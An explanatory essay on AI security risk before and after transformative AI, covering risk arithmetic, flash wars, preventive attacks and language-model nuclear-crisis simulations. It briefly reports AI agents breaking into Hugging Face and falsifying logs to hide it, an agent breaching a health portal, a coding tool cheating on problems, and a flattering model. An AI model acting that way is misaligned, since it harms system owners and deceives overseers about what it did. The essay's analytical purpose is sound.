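# Security risks from advanced AI before and after transformative AI

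## What "before", "after" and "more severe" mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many researchers and officials fear that AI, before or after that point, will make several kinds of disaster more likely: wars between states, attacks on computer networks, the release of engineered pathogens, seizures of power, and AI systems acting against human control. Security risk here means the risk of large-scale harm of these kinds, not ordinary accidents or job losses. The timing of the danger matters in practice because a government that expects the worst years to come before the transformation may want to get through them quickly, while one that expects them afterwards has reason to delay the transformation.

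Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree on this question in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The essays deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than transformative AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the uncertain years before AGI, whereas Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sees it in the speed of the race. The editors let each author define AGI, and the definitions differ enough to change what "before" refers to.

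### Where the boundary lies

AGI broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. He calls such phrases placeholders and would rather ask what a superintelligence could not do.

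Both terms describe what a system can do. Transformative AI is a term for what AI does to the world, and the system behind it need not resemble a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the concept for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and gave two definitions. The first is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second is more detailed, and a system qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

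- it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition
- it can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages
- it is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

An AI that sped up a few important sciences and was mediocre at everything else could therefore be transformative without being AGI. AGI can also exist for a time without being transformative, if a laboratory has it but few people use it yet.

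Karnofsky's two definitions can produce different dates. The first two tests in his longer version concern what AI is able to do, and he points out that systems able to do research alone might in practice work alongside human scientists. His shorter version concerns a transition that AI has actually brought on. Later definitions differ in the same way. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions somewhat ambiguous. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, their own definition requires only the potential for practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life. Convergence Analysis itself requires AI that causes such change. The period "before" ends when a developer has a working system if potential is enough, but otherwise lasts until firms, ministries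 and armies have reorganised their work, which may be much later. Unsurprisingly, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it.

It is also unclear how capable AI must be to count as transformative. Convergence Analysis cites a Google DeepMind scale on which "competent" AGI outperforms at least half of skilled adults, and the DeepMind team thinks rapid social change may begin at that level. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests that the benchmark for AI having revolutionised society is near-complete automation of human tasks, which could come years later.

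No one knows how long a working system will take to change society. Developers train a model, adjust it and release it; other firms build products on it; organisations then slowly change who does what. Convergence Analysis expects this process to be faster than it was for earlier technologies. It adds that the concept of adoption may not apply if the system is an AGI agent pursuing its own goals, because the pace would then depend on the agent's motives and abilities. The transition period is the years in which AI is already changing what attackers and states can do, but institutions and defences have not yet adjusted.

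If transformative AI is defined by its effects, a large enough catastrophe caused with AI can count as the transformation itself, so by definition it cannot happen "before" transformative AI. For example, Convergence Analysis's examples of transformative AI include a malicious actor who uses AI to develop and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone, and a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and entrench itself. It is better to draw the boundary by AI's effects on production, science and the strength of states, and to assign an attack to the period in which it began.

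### The dates in the RAND collection

The contributors' dates for AGI lie up to a generation apart, partly because they have different systems in mind.

| Author | What counts as AGI | Assumed date |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | A "digital-only" version: computers do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He takes no position on robotics. | By the end of 2027 |
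| Vaynman and Volpe | Highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people across most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s |
| Mueller | AI that does a broad range of complex, important tasks better or more efficiently than people, and can improve itself autonomously | Not before the 2030s, then more than a few years until economies and militaries have widely integrated it |
| Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans autonomously across multiple domains | In 15 to 30 years, i.e. roughly 2040 to 2055 |
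| Fearon | Present or future computer capabilities for tasks that until recently only people could do, or that people cannot do | None; today's AI is included |

Suppose a war breaks out in 2035. On Brundage's forecast, it comes seven years after digital AGI. For Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, it falls at about the time of arrival, and for Karl Mueller, in the years of integration at the earliest. For Kreps, it comes at least five years before AGI. Kreps's dangerous interim and Brundage's dangerous race can therefore cover the same calendar years, so their disagreement is partly about labels, though they also disagree about whether going faster would help. Brundage also distinguishes what AI is able to do from how it is used, and expects that demand for a human in the loop may persist long after 2027.

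As of October 2026, Brundage's deadline is less than fifteen months away, and the earliest year that Mueller allows is a little over three years away. By Fearon's usage, we have already passed the boundary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet still failed at tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. Brundage had predicted more for the end of 2025, when he expected AI to be superhuman in almost all of coding and mathematics. But the report's figures describe the systems of late 2025, and newer models have gone further, so the figures understate current capabilities and are a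 poor basis for dismissing his date of 2027. Use had spread quickly but unevenly. At least 700 million people used leading systems every week, including over half the population in some countries but probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If the boundary is defined by effects on society, it may therefore fall at different times in different places.

### Three meanings of "more severe"

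One period can be more dangerous than another in three ways. It can have a higher annual risk, the probability that a given catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It can have a higher cumulative risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once over the whole period. Or its worst plausible event can be worse, however unlikely that event is.

Annual and cumulative risk are connected by a short formula. If the annual risks in a period of n years are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

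cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance of getting through one year without the catastrophe. Their product is the chance of getting through all the years, and one minus that product is the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point. The years need not be independent, because each annual figure is conditional on the catastrophe not having happened in earlier years.

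The numbers in the following example are invented and estimate nothing.

| Period | Length | Annual risk | Calculation | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 years | 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |
| Transition | 2 years | 5% | 1 − 0.95² | 9.8% |
| After | 100 years | 0.1% | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ | 9.5% |

The transition has the highest annual risk, fifty times that of the century that follows, and the years before it rank second. It also has the highest cumulative risk, but only slightly higher than that of the century after it, and the years before rank last. If the final period lasts 103 years instead of 100, its cumulative risk exceeds the transition's, and if it lasts 200 years, its cumulative risk is 18.1%. Any annual risk that stays above some fixed level greater than zero adds up to near certainty given enough time. Anyone who compares the future "after" transformative AI with the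 few years before it therefore has to name an end date, since that choice can determine which period ranks as riskier.

The 9.5% is the risk in the final period if the catastrophe has not happened before then. At the beginning of the example, the chance that the catastrophe will first happen in that period is 8.2%, because there is about a one in seven chance that it will happen earlier. The risk over all 107 years is 22.3%, slightly less than the sum of the three figures in the table.

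The comparison so far ignores how much harm an attack would do. Suppose the worst attack in the years before transformative AI could kill a million people, and the worst in the century after it could kill everyone. On the third meaning, the century after would then rank as the most severe period, even though its annual risk is one in a thousand. Size and probability can be combined into an expected loss, but the result depends heavily on how much worse people judge extinction to be than a very large number of deaths, and they disagree about that.

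### Risks of waiting and risks of crossing

A long period and a short one can have the same cumulative risk for different reasons. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids are the usual example. Unless someone can deflect them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and its total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls a step risk a transition risk.

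A slowdown would affect the two kinds of risk differently. Suppose the two-year transition in the invented example took four years instead. If the 5% a year is a state risk, say because attackers have new tools and the old defences are still in place, the cumulative risk nearly doubles, to 18.5%. If the danger lies in the change itself, for instance in handing control to a system that turns out to be unsafe, the total stays at 9.8% and the annual figure falls to about 2.5%. The extra years then add no risk of this kind, and they could lower the total if engineers used them to make the system safer. The annual figure for the original two-year transition is not enough to tell which kind of risk it is.

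According to *Superintelligence 27*, one of a series of reading notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. That was a large part of his reason for regarding fast progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable. The same notes add, on the other side, that people now alive will probably die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of existing people, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2026), the best course is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.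 His conclusion depends on counting only existing people. A catastrophe is a far greater loss if future generations also count, and ordinary mortality does not threaten those generations as it threatens people now alive.

Real dangers rarely belong to only one class. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step, and it created a state risk that still exists. Transformative AI could do the same, for example if knowledge of how to make a pathogen became public during the transition and stayed public. The low annual risk in the final period of the example is therefore an assumption that needs an argument, because it holds only if the transition leads to a safer condition.

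### Severity and character

Two periods can have the same level of risk but need different defences because the kind of danger has changed. Four aspects of the danger matter most.

A defender first needs to know who can attack. States have cities and governments to lose, so threats of retaliation can restrain them. Individuals and small groups are harder to deter, and there are many more of them. Fearon thinks that if AI allowed anyone to build and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. The total risk could therefore rise even if fewer hostile states were able to attack.

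The weapon attackers use affects whether a defence exists. Developers can fix a software flaw once someone has found it, but a vaccine for a new pathogen may take months to develop. The weapon also determines how visible the attackers' preparations are, and so how much warning a government gets.

The speed of an attack limits what people can do once it has begun. Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides respond to one another faster than their commanders can follow. Such a war could start without anyone wanting it, and a telephone line between capitals may be too slow to stop it.

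A society can recover from some disasters, while others fix its future. It can rebuild a crippled power grid, but extinction is permanent, and a regime that AI had made extremely stable might last almost indefinitely. Whether recovery is possible also affects how to measure the risk. Only the first occurrence of an unrecoverable catastrophe matters, but a recoverable one can happen again, so the probability that it happens at least once understates the expected harm over a long period.

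In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, sorted the risks of AI into near, medium and long term. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a legal article that argues against giving up oversight for speed, adopts this scheme. It places cybersecurity breaches and machine-scale misinformation in the near term, wider access to biological weapons in the medium term, and AGI that people cannot control in the long term. The scheme orders dangers by when they become serious. It does not rank them by how large they will grow, and the earlier dangers need not end when the later ones begin. The medium-term risk was already a concern by 2025, when, as Bengio and colleagues report, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help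 in developing biological weapons.

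## Miscalculation between states on the way to AGI

Two governments can end up in a war that neither wants because each misjudges what the other is able or willing to do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both expect AI to make such misjudgements more likely. However, Kreps favours reaching AGI sooner, while Brundage warns against rushing.

### Kreps's case for a short passage

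Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. One state arms to protect itself. Its rival cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms as well, which the first state takes as proof of hostility. Eventually each side may fear that it will face a stronger opponent if it waits. Apart from any deliberate strike on a rival's AI programme, this fear can turn a standoff over another issue into a war.

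In her view, AI worsens the dilemma because outsiders can see missiles more easily than progress in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Companies also lead much of the work, on timetables that may differ from their governments', so a commercial misstep could start an escalation that no government chose. She compares this to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, with AGI-like precursors sooner, so similar uncertainty could last a generation.

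Kreps thinks AGI could improve matters once it exists, since she sees it mainly as a tool for forecasting. A government considering a blockade could ask how the blockade would affect politics inside the rival state, or how likely it was to widen the conflict through proxy forces. If both sides ran comparable simulations, they would at least share an estimate of what a given move might provoke. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible and proposes instead that governments and companies build and control their own platforms, with common rules for stress tests, input assumptions and the format of results.

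Her argument depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency, in which key governments and competing companies can see benchmark scores, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if designs and training data stay secret. This assumption matters more to her argument than speed does. If rivals can follow one another's progress, much of the uncertainty disappears on the slow path too, and without that visibility an early AGI leaves them guessing about something far more powerful. Speed helps in its own right only if some uncertainty remains however open the developers are, because fewer years then mean fewer chances for rivals to misread one another.

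The nuclear example also supports her argument less than it seems to. The dangerous period began when the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, and the crises came afterward, while governments were learning what the weapon meant. By analogy, the worst years would follow the arrival of AGI. Brundage concludes from the same history that stability takes time. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the American and Soviet militaries, and the two governments set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

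### Brundage's case against speed

Brundage begins with companies, which are tempted to skip some safety work because it takes time and being first brings an advantage. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He adds that developers used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 their published reports typically described outside tests lasting from a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but he argues that in that case developers should also have fixed more of the known or easily discovered faults before release, and they had not. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reportedly cheated on coding problems.

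Brundage claims that armies and ministries will face the same competitive pressure to cut corners as AI companies when they adopt AI, because a state that is more cautious than its rivals will fear falling behind. He concedes that slow procurement, risk aversion and a strong preference for human control may delay this, but he expects competition to overcome them. His examples of corner-cutting all come from companies, so his claim about states rests on analogy.

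He also argues that institutions adapt slowly. The competitive balance between AI companies regularly shifts within weeks or months. If the balance between states shifted that quickly, governments would have no time to develop new doctrines or learn how their rivals interpret particular moves.

### How a flash war would unfold

The crisis that depends most directly on speed is what Brundage calls a flash war, by analogy with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. In that episode American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, while automated trading programs reacted to one another. A military version might run as follows (the details are illustrative):

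1. Two rival armed forces let software detect threats and respond to them, or their commanders approve its recommendations almost automatically, because each fears that the slower side will lose.
2. One side's system mistakes something harmless, such as a network fault, for an attack.
3. It responds within seconds, perhaps by disabling one of the other side's radars.
4. The other system registers an attack, this time a real one, and retaliates.
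5. Each response seems to confirm what the opposing system had inferred, and the exchange grows.
6. Leaders find out when there is already serious damage, and must decide what to do before they understand how it began.

Only the second step involves an error. After that, both systems may work exactly as designed. In earlier crises, leaders had at least a little time to talk and assess each other's intentions. Brundage expects hotlines to be too slow for a flash war unless governments prepare them for one.

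A flash war would be harder to stop than a stock market crash, because an exchange can halt trading and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody has that power over two armies. But it may be easier to prevent, because armies choose which weapons to automate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear powers have promised, in one form or another, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Such promises make a flash war less likely to begin with nuclear weapons, but they do not cover conventional or cyber operations, from which it could spread.

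A flash war requires automation and haste but not AGI, so it could happen before AGI arrives. It would remain possible afterwards as long as armed forces left fast decisions to machines. AGI might be better at recognising false alarms, but commanders might also delegate more to it because it is competent.

### What a faster passage would have to achieve

Kreps's argument depends on how the annual risk of war during a short passage to AGI compares with the annual risk during a long wait. If the annual risk of a war through miscalculation were 1% while the world waited for AGI, the cumulative risk over 20 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. The 1% is invented, as neither Kreps nor Brundage gives a figure. A three-year passage would have a lower cumulative risk only if its annual risk stayed below about 6.5%, because 1 − 0.935³ is also roughly 18.2%.

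This assumes that the danger ends on the day AGI arrives. If some risk remains, a fair comparison must cover the same calendar years on both paths, so the fast path includes three years of passage followed by years with AGI. The table gives the highest annual risk during the passage that would still leave the fast path no worse than the other.

| Length of the slow path | Its cumulative risk at 1% a year | Limit for a three-year passage if the danger then ends | Limit if 0.5% a year remains |
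|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 14.0% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 20 years | 18.2% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| 30 years | 26.0% | 9.6% | 5.4% |

If the annual risk stays at 1% after AGI arrives, the limit is 1% in every row, and hurrying gains nothing. Kreps's case is therefore strongest if the alternative is a very long wait and AGI does calm relations between states. She expects this to happen through better forecasts and shared expectations, both of which depend on how governments choose to use the technology.

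Brundage forecast digital AGI by the end of 2027, little more than two years after he published his essay. The fast path in the table is therefore close to the world he describes, and he thinks the likely default outcome in that world is an international crisis or something worse. If he is right about that, the annual risk is well above the limits in the table, although not every crisis ends in war.

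Others at RAND have since tried to avoid relying on speed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path development takes, instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games. In his model, cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

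### Would a race stay visible?

Racing gives each side a reason to hide what it has. Kreps acknowledges that a state may end up at a disadvantage if it is open and its rival is not, and that China might calculate that secrecy is to its advantage. She hopes for small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. Brundage also wants to track computing power and describes more specifically what this would miss. Governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are easy to spot. They cannot easily tell who controls a data centre in a third country, what its chips are computing, or which algorithmic improvements let a developer get more out of them.

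Cutting corners also weakens the published evaluations that Kreps's observers would partly depend on, because a test that lasts a few days will usually find less than one that lasts months. Even an honest developer may not know what its model can do if it rushes the testing.

Commercial competition also encourages disclosure, since companies advertise new abilities to win customers and investors. In one recent episode, a visible jump in capability brought the American and Chinese governments' views of the risk closer together, much as Kreps predicts. When officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned to export controls, according to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. In spring 2026 Anthropic publicly revealed Mythos, a model that people across industry and government regarded as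 an unprecedented cyberweapon. Within weeks, alarm in both capitals had revived discussion of an emergency channel. But a military laboratory with a similar system would have had good reasons to keep it secret.

### Language models in simulated crises

Three experiments from 2026 give some idea of how AI advisers might behave in a nuclear crisis. They used existing language models, so they are evidence about the precursors of AGI.

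Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

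At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated to that level. No player used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenario's story.

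These games challenge Kreps's expectation that better forecasts will calm a crisis. The models predicted their opponents fairly well in games without a deadline, but sometimes failed badly as a deadline approached. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Trust in the opponent's word did not reliably help either. A game between two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 with similar credibility played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but they illustrate a gap in Kreps's argument, since knowing an opponent well leads to restraint only if the opponent is restrained.

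*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons. The prompt presented the task as a game in which a launch would win immediately and retaliation was impossible, and it did not mention civilians. In one scenario, the country was certain to win without a strike, yet four models launched in all 30 of their English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, its launch rate rose to 93% when it was explicitly told to reason in English and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Because a strike always wins by design, the launch rates reveal little about deterrence between two nuclear powers. The effect of language is more relevant to miscalculation, because two governments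 that consulted the same model in their own languages might receive different advice.

The largest of the three experiments produced much lower rates of nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. The share of answers to the escalation scenarios that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

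The answers also varied when the researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. The models gave the same answer all five times for 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

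GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games, and launched in every one of Touchent's English runs. So there is no general escalation rate to use in a risk estimate. None of the three studies gave human players the same task, so it is also unclear how people would have acted. However, Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

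Unstable answers are probably the easier problem for a shared forecasting system, since users could run a model many times and report the full range of results. Getting rivals to trust the inputs would be harder, because a state that wants its opponent to back down has a reason to exaggerate its own resolve. A government could also use a good forecast of a rival's breaking point to push the rival to that point. If both sides use the same methods, they might even get the same wrong answer. It seems more realistic for each government to keep its own models and compare forecasts with the other to find out where they disagree, though even that would require both to reveal something about how they expect to fight.

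### Brundage's predictions so far

Brundage dated several of his forecasts, so they can be checked. He expected that by the end of 2025, AI would be superhuman at coding and mathematics, transform cybersecurity, and make biological attacks dramatically easier. He also expected significantly more autonomous systems, with economic effects that more people would notice. He was wrong about coding, at least by that date, since Bengio and colleagues found agents reliable only on short tasks. Checking the biological forecast requires separate evidence.

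He did better on cybersecurity and autonomy, though he was early, as Mythos appeared a few months after his deadline. Later in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

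An error of a few months matters little in a comparison with Kreps, who assumes 15 to 30 years. But skill at breaking into networks does not show that digital AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, and the deadline for that prediction has not yet passed. There has been no flash war, but this is weak evidence against him because even with an annual risk of 5%, nineteen years out of twenty would pass without one.

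### The US–China incident channel

In 2025, Brundage saw no public evidence of much preparation for flash wars. The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. According to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement refers to AI.

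The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had been launched and that the two countries were establishing the channel, as reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

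Such a channel could help most when an AI system does something that looks like a hostile act by a state. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Quickly telling the other government that the agent had escaped from a test could keep it from treating the intrusion as an attack. But the government sending the message has to know about the incident. Triolo points out that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The recipient would also have to believe the message, since a state that had ordered the intrusion could also blame a runaway agent.

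Even over a reliable channel, a warning that had to pass from a company to a ministry and then to another capital would be too slow for a flash war. The two governments would therefore have to agree beforehand on what their military systems may do without a human decision. So far, Bessent has announced only that the two governments expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology.

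## Preventive attacks on a rival's AI programme

A government may also start a conflict deliberately because it expects AI to make a rival too strong to resist later. Such a preventive attack is usually illegal, whereas a pre-emptive attack, which forestalls a blow the attacker believes is imminent, may be legal. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. He uses the term loosely to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missiles. An attacker could target chip factories, data centres, power plants or the models themselves, or could threaten, corrupt or kill the people who build and finance them.

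### The window before a breakthrough

The pressure to attack should be greatest before transformative AI, because an attack can achieve more then. Damaging a data centre may set back a project that has not finished training its model. Once the rival has a finished system, it can store copies in several places and use them to strengthen its cyber defences, its industry and in time its armed forces. An attack then achieves less and risks a more dangerous response. A government that expects this has a reason to attack early, even if it would rather not attack at all.

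Acting very early is also unattractive, since nobody can tell years ahead which project will succeed or what the result will be worth. In an earlier paper, summarised in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, Mueller points out that uncertainty about AGI may strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. The most dangerous time is therefore probably when a rival seems close to a breakthrough but has not yet used it.

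### The decision as an inequality

A government that weighed the matter coolly would attack if

(q₀ − q₁) × L > C

Here q₀ is the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead if nobody attacks it, q₁ is the same chance after an attack, L is the loss the government would suffer from such a lead, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Leaders do not know these values and have to act on estimates. If, for example, L is 100 and C is 20, an attack is worthwhile only if it reduces the rival's chance of a decisive lead by more than 0.2.

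| | Chance without an attack | Chance after an attack | Reduction | Reduction × loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders believe | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 30 | Attack |
| What is true | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 5 | Hold back |

The leaders expect a net gain of 10 but lose 15 on average, because they overestimate both how likely the rival is to gain a decisive lead and how much of that danger an attack would remove. The opposite mistakes would have led them to leave a truly dangerous rival alone. Mueller therefore thinks that stability depends less on the speed of progress towards AGI, or even its real consequences, than on what decision-makers believe about them. James Fearon, for example, doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, but a government might attack anyway if it feared that AGI could.

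The expected loss from attacking depends heavily on the risk of a wider war. Suppose the attack itself brings a loss of 5 and a general war would bring a loss of 100, as much as the rival's victory. A 15% chance of general war then gives the total of 20 used in the table. At a 30% chance, the total is 35, and even leaders with the exaggerated beliefs in the first row would not attack.

A government that knew the true figures in the table would still choose covert sabotage if it cost only 2, because a reduction of 0.02 is enough to justify that cost. Mueller similarly writes that if an attack is cheap, a state has little incentive to refrain even if the odds of success are tiny. More accurate beliefs could therefore prevent an open strike without preventing sabotage. An operation small enough to hide will usually do less damage, which limits its appeal, and the attacker also has to consider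 what happens if the other side finds out.

### What governments might believe

There is some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how aggressive a response people favour. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A more aggressive response need not be an attack, and the participants did not have to bear the consequences of their advice. But their disagreements came partly from how they defined AGI, which suggests that governments could disagree in the same way over the same intelligence reports.

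China's beliefs matter most in the usual scenario, in which American companies are ahead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that China will follow American development closely and that American security will probably be too weak to prevent this monitoring. On that assumption, Chinese leaders would have a fairly accurate view of the technical facts. They would have less reason to attack if they doubted that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and the paper adds that such doubt appears to be more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

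Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States get to AGI first, because it expects to be better at using the technology. Its priority would then be to steal American research, which an attack would damage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private company.

American arguments for racing could undermine this patience. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, a rival that accepts the argument has a motive to prevent an American victory. Persuading Washington that second place would be ruinous may also raise Beijing's estimate of L in the inequality.

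### Attacks to keep a lead

A state that already has AGI could also attack, to stop others from getting it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

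Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the available preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict includes extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. According to passages that Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up. Leaders must also believe that they can use force without setting off a general war that would ruin them just as surely.

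The inequality suggests why a leader might be more willing to attack than a laggard. The leader knows AGI is possible because it has seen its own system work, and that system may give it better tools for sabotage. But it also has less to fear, because a rival that catches up may achieve only parity, and it might prefer to rely on its lead rather than risk a war.

This finding complicates the claim that the danger comes mainly before the transformation, but less than it first appears to. To protect its monopoly, a state would probably attack between the arrival of AGI and its wide integration, before its rivals had built their own systems. That period is still before or during the transformation. Once several states have AGI and are using it, none has a monopoly to protect, although each could still fear the next advance.

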